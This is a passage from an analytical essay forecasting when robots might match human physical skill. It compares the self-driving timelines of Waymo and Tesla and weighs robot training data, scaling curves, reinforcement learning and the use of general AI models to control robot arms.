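| October 2015 | The same man rides alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel |
| October 2020 | The public can hail driverless cars in part of the Phoenix area |
| February 2023 | Waymo reports a million miles with no human driver |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week |
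| November 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week |

The length of the wait depends on when you start counting. The Taco Bell car was less general than a GPT-4-level robot, because engineers had prepared its route. Waymo's software of about 2016 is a closer match. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says it handled 99% of cases correctly, and that people thought they could extrapolate from there to 99.99%. Neither Cotra nor Lee disputes that the date proved very hard to predict.

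Counting from 2016, the public waited about four years for driverless rides in one area, and Waymo took about nine to build up a safety record in several large cities. Counting from the Taco Bell trip, those waits were more than eight years and about thirteen. Language models took about three and a half years to get from GPT-4 to doing self-contained tasks that take a person a working day with 80% reliability.

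Driving is also only one task. Taxi drivers lift suitcases and clean the back seat too, which Waymo's cars don't do. The cars are therefore a precedent for reaching human-level performance on one difficult task, not on a whole occupation or most physical work.

### Safer than people, with some help

Waymo's cars are now clearly safer than the average human driver. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95% reduction means about 3 serious crashes instead of 58.

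Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for those that people don't report to the police, but it doesn't adjust the rate for serious ones. The comparison is also limited because the human figures exclude freeways and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so it is a lower standard than a skilled driver. An 82% reduction is probably large enough that the cars are also safer than a careful professional, but Waymo's figures don't include that comparison.

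Self-driving cars are not yet fully automated, because they still need help from people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles.

Requests for human help hardly reduce the labor saved. At 30 miles an hour, a car would go nearly seven hours between requests. If each took two minutes to resolve, people would spend about half a percent of the driving time on them. Most of the benefit came long before cars could drive without any human help, which supports Lee's prediction that companies will settle for automating 95% to 99% of a job.

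Growth has been slower than Waymo expected. Weekly rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025, but the next doubling took about a year and a half. In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana predicted that the company would provide more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). By early November, it was providing about half that many.

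Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with driving ability. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It needs permission to operate, and Claims Journal expects its progress to be much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. It also needs money. The Alphabet division containing Waymo, whose cars operate in 15 US cities, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Joshua Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, Fortune). These obstacles delay the spread of a working machine, so they shouldn't count towards the time it takes to build one. Warehouse robots would at least not need a state commission's approval to carry passengers.

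### Tesla's twenty-month doubling

The only estimate of driving progress in the same units as METR's software trend is for Tesla, not Waymo. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. METR estimated in July 2025 that FSD's time horizon had doubled about every 20 months.

METR used data from a website, Tesla FSD Tracker, rather than setting the cars tasks. The site combines surveys of owners with data from two tracking apps. For each version of the software, METR took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over. It dropped versions with too few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway.

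Suppose that disengagements happen at random and are k minutes apart on average. The chance of driving for t minutes without one is then

P(t) = e^(−t/k),

and this equals one half when t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k. If drivers took over once an hour on average, the 50% time horizon would be about 42 minutes.

In software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder too, but an hour's drive is mostly a longer version of a ten-minute drive. The driving horizon therefore measures how rarely the car fails, while the software horizon also measures how complicated a task the model can do.

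AI is still improving much more slowly at driving than at software tasks. Doubling the driving horizon halves the failure rate, so cutting failures a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings, or about 11 years at Tesla's pace. In software, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. A hundredfold cut in failures would therefore take nearly eight doublings, or less than two and a half years at METR's latest estimate of 110 days per doubling.

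The Tesla estimate is weak evidence about how fast driving can improve. Owners may turn FSD on only where they expect it to work, and a nervous driver may take over when the car would have been fine. METR thinks the bigger problem is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR couldn't tell what the claim meant, and Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for a comparable estimate.

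METR's data end in 2025, and it is unclear whether Tesla has improved faster since then. Hubbard reports that Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though its cars drove 18% further. But the rate of remote assistance stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, especially as Waymo had stopped driving on freeways for more than two months and nearly half of its third-quarter miles were driven without a passenger.

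### Picking arms and lunch deliveries

Warehouse picking robots also got stuck at a 99% success rate. In 2015, Pinto and Gupta had a robot practice grasping for 700 hours, and it then succeeded 80% of the time. A year later, a team led by Levine reported 94.6% accuracy in predicting grasps, using about 3,000 hours of data. Companies then built "arm farms", where robots practiced for months and eventually succeeded 99% of the time. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, getting from 99% to 99.99% was almost as hard as everything before it, because each unfamiliar item could lower the success rate again.

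Going from a 99% success rate to 99.99% means 100 times fewer failures. Knuhtsen and colleagues mistakenly put it at 81 times. They estimate that 40% of the early arms' failures needed a person to step in. At 600 picks an hour and six minutes per stoppage, an arm with a 99% success rate would lose about 14 minutes for every hour it ran. At 99.99%, it would lose about nine seconds. Staff often had to pause the whole warehouse line to reach the arm safely, so the real loss could be much larger.

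Whether an arm paid for itself depended on what it handled as well as its success rate. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that an arm picking mixed goods for online orders took three and a half years to become cheaper per pick than a person, even though many such arms had to succeed more than 99% of the time. An arm handling parcels could become cheaper in just over a year with a success rate of 95%. Parcels are fairly uniform, so a second attempt usually works, and they are heavy enough to tire people out. Several companies told Knuhtsen and colleagues that they had realized too late that parcels were the better place to start.

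Starship's delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. Lee saw them working at George Mason University about six years before his debate with Cotra, and wrote that they seemed on the verge of being everywhere. Starship is now much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Lee can't say exactly why Starship's robots have been slow to spread, but he doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. He suspects a combination of repairs, maintenance labor, and thin profits on each delivery. If he is right, Starship is good evidence that capable robots can take many years to spread, but almost no evidence of how long it takes to make them capable. Its example therefore matters more to forecasters who use "human-level" to mean that robots are everywhere than to those who use it to mean that robots are as skilled as people.

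### Is this a better year to start?

Levine's first reply to Patel is that perception has improved. In 2009, he says, engineers could build a vision system good enough for an excellent demonstration, but they hit a "brick wall" when they tried to make it work more generally. Robot developers now start with models that recognize objects in a much wider range of scenes. Levine says this makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009, but he does not claim that robotics is easier than driving.

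Better perception surely spares robots some of the delay that self-driving cars faced. But the cars benefited from much of the same progress. Neural networks transformed image recognition from 2012 onwards, yet Waymo didn't offer the public driverless rides until 2020, and then only in one area. If poor perception had been the only obstacle, those rides should have come sooner.

It also matters less in some workplaces than in others. A factory can fix the lighting and present every part at the same angle, which is how robots managed there for decades with hardly any vision. Homes benefit more, because no two kitchens look alike. In care work, a robot would have to recognize that a resident is dizzy or in pain, often from small signs that the resident is trying to hide, which is much harder than recognizing a walking frame.

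Levine adds that modern models have some common sense. A language model can give a reasonable answer about what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign without having experienced a fall. No self-driving car could have done that in 2009. This should help most with the rare problems that delayed self-driving cars, and it is probably the biggest difference between where those cars started and where robots are starting now. Levine describes the answers as reasonable guesses, though, not expert behavior. A guess may be enough to keep a household robot off a wet floor, but a care worker moving someone with a recent hip operation needs to know which movements are dangerous.

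### What a mistake costs

Levine's argument about mistakes is more persuasive. A robot that drops a spoon can pick it up, finish the job and learn from the error, but a car can't undo hitting a cyclist. For the same reason, a parent might let a child wash dishes without close supervision but would never let a five-year-old learn to drive alone.

Waymo's figures show how much time this could save. The average driver in its comparison has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time driving. A driverless car has to do at least that well. If a household would accept a robot that broke a glass once every 40 hours of work, the robot could fail about 220 times as often as the driver. Closing that gap would take nearly eight doublings, or 13 years at Tesla's pace. The 40-hour figure is invented, but a standard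 ten times stricter would still save more than seven years.

In factories, some robot mistakes are minor and others are expensive. In the Korean motor plant, a person took 47 seconds to fix a failed cable connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a stoppage on a car assembly line costs about $2 million an hour, so a robot that halted the line for that long would cost the company roughly $26,000. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by putting the robot at a bench away from the line and keeping a stock of finished parts to use while its mistakes are fixed. They can therefore use robots at some stations well before the robots are reliable enough for others.

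Safe tasks are harder to separate from dangerous ones in homes. A badly folded shirt does no harm, but a robot that makes dinner also handles knives and hot oil, perhaps near a toddler. A robot can't run a household by doing only the tasks where mistakes are harmless. The argument therefore supports an early laundry robot much better than an early housekeeping robot.

Care work comes closest to driving. Someone who falls while a robot is helping them out of bed may break a hip, and the robot can't undo that by trying again. But care work also includes washing linen and carrying meals, where a mistake can usually be fixed in a few minutes.

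### Starting with a small job

These differences matter because, as Levine points out, a robot can start with a narrow job and take on more as it improves. Waymo also started narrow, in one part of the Phoenix area, but its smallest useful job was still a complete trip through traffic, with the dangers that involves. A robot can earn money by loading nuts at a single station while somebody else does the steps before and after.

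Starting with narrow tasks makes robots useful sooner, but it doesn't necessarily bring forward the date when they can do the whole job. The picking arms had an extremely narrow job, and Amazon still kept about a quarter of its catalog away from them because those items were too likely to cause failures. Factories can work within such limits for decades. In a home, a machine that only folds laundry has to be worth its price and floor space, and its owner still has to cook and clean.

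Levine also concedes that handling objects is in some ways a "much, much harder problem" than driving. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake, nearly always while avoiding contact with other objects, whereas a robot constantly has to touch things that may bend, spill or break. Robots don't need to be as reliable as self-driving cars, which could save years on each task, but the variety of tasks adds some of those years back.

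The balance between the two varies by job. Self-driving cars probably make the wait look too long for folding, packing and carrying, where people can tolerate mistakes and a second attempt usually works. A robot that lifts frail people would need to be about as dependable as a driverless car, and would have to learn a task with far more physical contact. For that job, the four to nine years that Waymo needed after its software reached 99% would be fast.

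## Can more data and practice close the gap?

Robots might need less time than self-driving cars did if they had enough examples to learn from. But companies have to record most robot data, pairing pictures of a scene with the movements somebody made in response, whereas language models could train on text that was already online.

### A shortfall of 100,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at all the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest collection of teleoperated robot data reported by then contained about one year of data and took slightly less than a year to record. At that rate, robots would need about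 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, and uses the figure to argue that teleoperation alone won't produce them soon. Anyone who treats the figure as a forecast must assume that recording never speeds up, that robots need as much data as chatbots, and that only recorded robot movements count as training data.

Recording has already sped up. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a 2025 result from Generalist based on over 270,000 hours of manipulation data. That is about 31 years of data, which cuts the shortfall from a factor of 100,000 to roughly 3,200. Figure is collecting recordings of people even faster. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Figure's Index dataset, which grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that pace, Index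 would reach 100,000 years of experience in about 48 years, or in about five if the pace doubled every year.

The amount robots need is harder to estimate. People can cook and fold laundry by age 20, so 100,000 years of experience can't be necessary in principle. Much of a chatbot's training text also covers subjects, such as tax law, that don't help with physical tasks like loading a dishwasher. But nobody knows how to train a robot as efficiently as a child learns, and an hour of robot data may be less useful than it sounds. *Physical AI* points out that the moments in a robot recording are so similar that much of a dataset is effectively repeated.

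### Where the data could come from

Teleoperation records the position of every joint matched to what the cameras saw, which is exactly the data a robot needs. But it is slow, because each hour of data requires a robot, an operator and somebody to put the objects back. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, notes that teleoperated data often come from a narrow range of places and tasks.

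People can record demonstrations in more places if they don't have to bring a robot. *RDT2* describes over 10,000 hours of household demonstrations collected with a portable hand-held device. But a robot's arm may not be able to reproduce what a person's arm did. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai et al., 2026) concludes that engineers who use such recordings still have to get the robot to make stable contact with objects.

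Video of people is by far the largest source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding things. But video doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes, and Goldberg doesn't expect software to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images in the foreseeable future.

Video can help even without precise movement data. Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tried two ways of using it in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026). In the first, a network inferred a rough code for the action between frames. This helped when robot data were scarce, but the benefit faded as they added more. In the second, GPT-5 described what the hands were doing, and robots trained on those descriptions did better with unfamiliar objects and tasks. None of the extra kinds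 of data they tried, including video and recordings of other robots, significantly improved performance on tasks the robot already knew.

Robots may also need a lot of robot data before they can learn from human data. Physical Intelligence found that its models represented human and robot recordings in similar ways only after pretraining on a large, varied set of robot data. Figure trained its latest model in the opposite order, pretraining on human behavior and then adding robot data. Figure argues in *Project Go-Big* that humanoids have an advantage in learning from human data because they see and move much as people do.

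Robots can practice quickly and at low cost in simulation. Figure trained the Helix 02 network that handles balance and walking entirely in simulation, with over 200,000 copies running in parallel, and the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Even if each copy ran only at normal speed, an hour would provide about 23 years of practice. Handling objects is much harder to simulate than walking. Whether a glass slips depends on friction and tiny deformations at the fingertips, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimeter can make the robot drop it. Better simulators, perhaps built with the help of general AI models, could change this.

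The last source of data is the robot's own practice. Only this source includes the robot's mistakes, but someone has to supply the robot, supervise it and pay for what it breaks.

### What each source added to π0.5

Physical Intelligence measured how much several of these sources contribute. For its π0.5 model, it recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. Black, Brown and colleagues report in *π0.5* that 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, robots in laboratories, and captioned images from the web.

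The researchers then retrained the model, leaving out a different data source each time, and asked it to put particular objects away. The success rates in the table come from Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025).

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
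| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but helped a lot with unfamiliar ones, presumably because the robot had to recognize an object before it could pick it up. Data from other robots helped with both. The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than familiar ones, which suggests the unfamiliar set was easier to grasp, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

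Another experiment varied the number of training homes from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training examples the same, so that any gain came from variety. Performance generally rose with the number of homes. With all 104, π0.5 did about as well in new homes as a version trained in those homes. Even a model trained in the test homes did much worse without the data from other sources.

This result is more encouraging about working in unfamiliar places than about skill. If training in the test homes no longer helps, something other than unfamiliarity causes the remaining failures, and recording data in another thousand homes may not fix them. The result covers only simple tidying and bed-making, mostly in mock homes. The scores also give partial credit, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%.

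### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran a larger and stricter test in September 2026. Its founder announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids controlled by its new model, Helix 2.5 (Adcock, 2026). The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) gives the details of Figure's report. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the chores. But the chores were not new to the robots, because engineers had used recordings made elsewhere to train a separate version of the same pretrained model for each one. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

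| Chore | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text rounds the 8% up to 9%. The human recordings made a big difference, since the two versions had the same design and the same training for each chore. But the weaker version started from random settings, whereas most VLAs start from a vision-language model. The test shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but can't show whether it is better than the usual pretraining.

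The three chores were also not rare in Index. Figure says none made up more than 1.9% of the data, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At the current rate of collection, 1.9% of one week's recordings would be about 6,700 hours.

Strict scoring makes the robots look clumsier than they are. If there were 14 equally difficult toys, a 40% success rate means that the robot dealt with about 94% of them, after any retries, compared with about 81% without Index. Pretraining therefore cut the failure rate per toy to about a third, which raised the share of tidy rooms from 5% to 40%. To tidy 99 rooms out of 100, the robot could fail on only about one toy in 1,400, which would require halving the failure rate six or seven more times.

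Rival developers were unimpressed. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization (Li, 2026, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*). Sunday's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, though each trial involved only one garment and the robot didn't have to walk around an unfamiliar house. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing a competing system, said the results proved that robots trained by imitation can't generalize at all.

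Zhao's point is fair, but Ensslen's standard is too strict, because the robot had to generalize to make 94 beds in homes it had never entered. Li adds that the 30 homes still looked like well-lit showrooms. The robot also needs to work faster. In Figure's demonstration, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### A head start on new tasks

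Pretraining can also shorten the training each new task needs. The most careful test is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 tasks of its own. It then trained them further on individual tasks and compared them with models trained on each task alone. The real-world trials ran in random order, and the evaluators did not know which model was running.

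The pretrained models were also tested on five complicated new tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple or fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. They got significantly further than single-task models on four of the tasks and finished significantly more often on two. On one of the five tasks, setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model given 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task model given all of them, which never finished. In simulation, pretrained models matched single-task models with less than 30% of the data.

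That would help most in workplaces where jobs change often, but some recording was still necessary. Without the extra training, the team's pretrained models did no better overall than single-task models in simulation, even on tasks included in their pretraining, and did worse in ordinary real-world trials. A mistake in how the team scaled the data may have held them back.

### Prediction error and finished work

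Companies are spending heavily on data partly because they hope progress will be predictable. Language models' prediction error falls along a power law, which for data has the form

E(D) = E₀ + a D^(−b).

Here D is the amount of data, E₀ is the error that no amount of data would remove, and a and b come from fitting the curve. The smaller b is, the more data it takes to reduce the error. If b is 0.1, about what OpenAI's researchers found for language models in 2020, halving the removable error takes about 1,000 times as much data. If b is 0.3, it takes about ten times as much.

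In 2024, Sartor and Thompson combined the results of 327 papers and found an early sign that robots might follow such curves. Performance improved roughly as a power law with data, model size and computing power, according to the summary in *Teach and Grow* (2026). The papers used different robots, tasks and scoring, so the result is more useful as a sign that scale helps than for predicting how any particular robot will perform.

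Companies have since measured curves on their own data. Generalist reported a power law in 2025 and found that small models stop improving as the data grow. Figure trained four models on Index data, doubling the amount each time. It predicted the fourth model's error from the first three and was off by 0.54% of the total improvement. That is accurate, but the data grew only eightfold, while some trends for language models hold over a factor of more than ten million.

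These curves measure how well a model predicts the next movement in a recording, which is only loosely related to how much work it finishes. In the recordings, a person keeps the task on course, but a robot acting alone drifts into positions the person never got into. The average error also barely changes when a rare bad movement breaks a glass.

Even for language models, the link between prediction error and task performance is unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict task performance from prediction error and found that a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

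Some researchers have measured robots' task performance directly. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates on 25 tasks rose steadily as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three types of robot. Toyota's team also found steady gains as it added data, but only in simulation. It measured the share of steps completed because success rates were too low to compare.

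More data of the same kind may not make robots precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth and precision are largely separate, and that robotics has mostly scaled up breadth. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that extra data helped with new tasks but not with old ones. Data from many homes and robots should therefore help robots more in reaching GPT-4 level than in progressing from there to skilled work.

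### Practice

Practice is better suited to closing the second part of the gap. In imitation learning, the robot copies what a person did, including the hesitations, and doesn't learn which of its own habits cause problems. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts.

Physical Intelligence applied this to a version of π0.6 in November 2025. The robots first learned each task from demonstrations and then attempted it themselves, while people sometimes took over to correct them. A second network learned to estimate, at any moment, how much longer the robot would take to succeed. If it predicts 40 seconds before a one-second movement and 35 seconds afterwards, the movement has saved four seconds, so the system labels it as good. The engineers then trained the robot's model on both good and bad movements, with their labels, and told it to produce good ones.

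On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, this more than doubled the number of tasks the robots finished in an hour and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made coffee for 13 hours. If robots make twice as many attempts and fail half as often per attempt, they have about as many failures per hour as before, so an attendant would be just as busy but the robots would finish twice as much work.

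That is a real advance in both speed and reliability, which more demonstrations might not have delivered. But it halved the failure rate only once, on tasks the company trained individually. Starting from 95% success per action, a robot needs five or six halvings to load a dishwasher reliably, and each is harder than the last because there are fewer failures to learn from. A robot that fails 5% of the time will fail 100 times in 2,000 attempts. At a 0.1% failure rate, it needs 100,000 attempts to fail as often. At one attempt a minute, that would take a single robot more than two months of continuous work, but a thousand robots could do it in under two hours.

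Recovery from failure may need special attention. Domae and colleagues sorted robot-learning methods into 21 groups and placed none of them in the category for stopping safely and recovering from failure. They say this has not yet become a central research goal for robot foundation models. The engineers who install a robot therefore still have to decide what it does after a mistake.

### Learning on the job

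A thousand robots are too expensive to keep only for practice, so Levine wants them to cover their cost by working. In Patel's interview, he described a loop in which robots become good enough to do a useful job, improve with the experience, and then take on more jobs, which give them more experience. Goldberg also thinks working robots are the best way to close the data gap, but he would put them to work sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering, whose behavior is easier to guarantee.

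Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data, by his estimate far more than the largest teleoperated collection. Ambi used the data to improve sorting and then to teach robots to stack packages, a very different skill.

The example also shows the loop's limits. Those figures imply about 520 packages an hour, and Goldberg says the robots still drop a few an hour. If that means three, they drop about one package in 170, even after all that experience. Ambi may have had little reason to do better, since a dropped package costs little and a person can pick it up. When customers drive the loop, improvement tends to stop once they are satisfied, which can be well before the robot matches a skilled worker.

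Language models are a further reason for caution. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots, but that use did not automatically make the models better. Developers learned from users' ratings and conversations, but most conversations don't show whether the answer was right. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics came instead from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

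Robots should have an easier time, because a camera can often check the result. But somebody still has to define success for each job, remove misleading recordings, retrain the model and check that the new version can still do the old tasks. Nobody has measured how long this cycle takes for a general-purpose robot. *Teach and Grow* points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot goes to work, and don't cover a robot that keeps turning new experience into reusable skills.

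The loop also can't start until somebody wants the robot. A warehouse can profit from a machine that only sorts packages, so experience will build up there first, but only with packages. Few households would pay for a robot that leaves toys on the floor in 60% of its attempts to tidy up. Until robots are good enough to sell to households, companies will have to keep renting homes and paying people to record their chores.

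## Could advances in general AI shorten the wait?

Robot companies might not need to rent as many homes or record as many chores if general AI models could supply what their data lack. But until recently, robots gained little from each new general model. As ameliakmichael pointed out, the small vision-language models that robots use are already good enough. Robots are weaker at control, which companies train on their own recordings.

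ameliakmichael describes four ways this could change. Future models might control robots themselves, build accurate simulators, extract movements from existing video, or invent better training methods. None of these would necessarily need much new robot data, so forecasts based on how quickly companies collect it could be too slow. Researchers tested versions of all four in 2026.

### A general model at the controls

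To control a robot, a general model has to judge positions accurately from camera images and choose movements quickly enough. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that models could rarely judge positions accurately, even with unlimited time. The models directed a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, and the simulation paused while they chose movements. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the image, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

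OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. It was not built for robots, but an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results after five tries (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

The robotics company XDOF has since measured how fast such models are improving. In its Ember-0 test, a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later. The newer model could unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. The failure rate fell by just over a quarter, from 80.4% to 58.8%. If it kept falling by the same proportion every two months, it would reach 1% in a little over two years, but two results are too few to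 establish a trend.

General models also cope much better with unfamiliar layouts. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites results from RoboDojo, a benchmark that rearranges the scene. Models trained for robots typically kept 12% to 16% of their original success rate, while Astra kept 87%. An arm controlled by Astra may therefore be the closest yet to a GPT-4-level robot, at least for tabletop work.

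Astra is still imprecise, slow and expensive. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that a single decision took 18.56 seconds, and that one task with a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. A loading station at BMW has a 37-second cycle, enough time for about two such decisions.

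### Writing tools and supervising a VLA

A general model can save time by making fewer decisions. Ge and colleagues had one AI agent write reusable tools in code, such as a complete pick-and-place motion, while a second agent chose which tool to use and where. Across five simulated tasks, four models succeeded 18% of the time when they chose each fingertip movement and 53% of the time when they used the tools. Three of the four were also faster with the tools. On a real robot, Astra used the tools to fold clothes successfully in 8 of 10 trials, taking about four minutes each time.

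Programs can also beat trained models at dexterous tasks. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), programs written by coding agents solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with two robot arms 99% of the time, compared with 25% for the best of five trained models. In one version of a test that involved pinching tongs, the agents raised their program's success rate from 0% to 100% by refining it.

Another option is to let a VLA propose the movements and have a general model accept, change or replace them. This only helps if the general model can detect the VLA's mistakes. Berman and colleagues found that on familiar tasks, every general model they tried made the VLA worse. Mythos Preview overrode good movements too often. On three new tasks that the VLA could never do alone, the strongest models sometimes succeeded. 数智前线 reports a later test in which vetting a VLA's proposed movements raised its success rate from 5.83%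 to 25.83% with no new data or training. Supervision therefore seems most useful where the VLA is weakest, so it should help robots more with new tasks than with ones they have practiced.

### Simulators and old video

Better simulators would save years of recording only if skills learned in them also worked on real robots. Astra can already do some of the work of building simulations. According to 机器之心, a researcher gave it camera footage and movement data from a real demonstration, and it calibrated the cameras, estimated the physical properties of the scene and rebuilt the scene in a standard simulator. This shows that general models can speed up the engineering, but not that a robot trained in the simulation would succeed in the real scene.

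In a test reported in *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents had to write programs for pushing a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but only one did on a real robot, where friction and the block's movements were less predictable.

For existing video to replace robot recordings, a model would have to infer the finger movements and forces that the camera doesn't show. In another demonstration that 机器之心 describes, Astra watched a video of a person doing a new task and then got a robot arm to do it on the first try. But Astra may have needed only the order of the steps from the video, so the demonstration is weak evidence that a model could recover finger movements and forces from thousands of years of YouTube video.

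### Agents that train robots

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether coding agents could improve the training itself. A person first helped the agents build a workstation that could automatically reset the objects and check the result. The agents then ran experiments on real robots, studied the failures and rewrote the training code. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties.

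The 99% success rate allowed for eight retries, so a robot with only a 40% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would also reach it. Still, the agents did in hours what usually takes people a lot of supervision and tuning.

With eight robots instead of one, the time to learn the block-pushing task fell from about five hours to two, and the time to learn pin insertion fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Learning was only two to three times as fast with eight times the robots. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's results, and the robots were idle for more of the time.

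Agents can also train controllers that react much faster than they do. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents control every joint of two simulated humanoids playing soccer. In one version, the agents had a graphics processor and reinforcement learning software, and most of them trained a network to move the robots. The agents won 4 of 20 matches in this version, all with trained networks. In the other version, they wrote the walking motions by hand and won none of 20. Because the agents used known methods, the result is evidence that AI can take over a robotics engineer's work, but little evidence about whether it can invent a better way to train robots.

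### Could a remote worker run the robot?

Binder (2026) argues more generally, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning. People have also done skilled physical work through machines for decades, including handling radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, building structures underwater with submersibles, and performing surgery. Binder concludes that machines mainly lack a competent operator, and that such an AI would be one.

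If Binder is right, skilled robots could follow soon after AI masters remote work, even if robot data are still scarce. But Binder says current systems are not close to doing all remote work, and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks support that.

The argument also depends on what counts as remote work. Teleoperating a robot is itself a remote job, so an AI that could do *every* remote job could operate robots by definition. A more useful definition covers only office work. An AI that could do all remote office work would still have to learn to operate a robot, as people learn to use remote controls. How quickly it learned would depend on its reaction speed, its feel for physical work and how many attempts it needed.

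**Reaction speed.** Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 decisions a second. The general models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4 a second, so they were at least 200 times too slow. OpenAI's fast mode for Astra at most doubles its speed.

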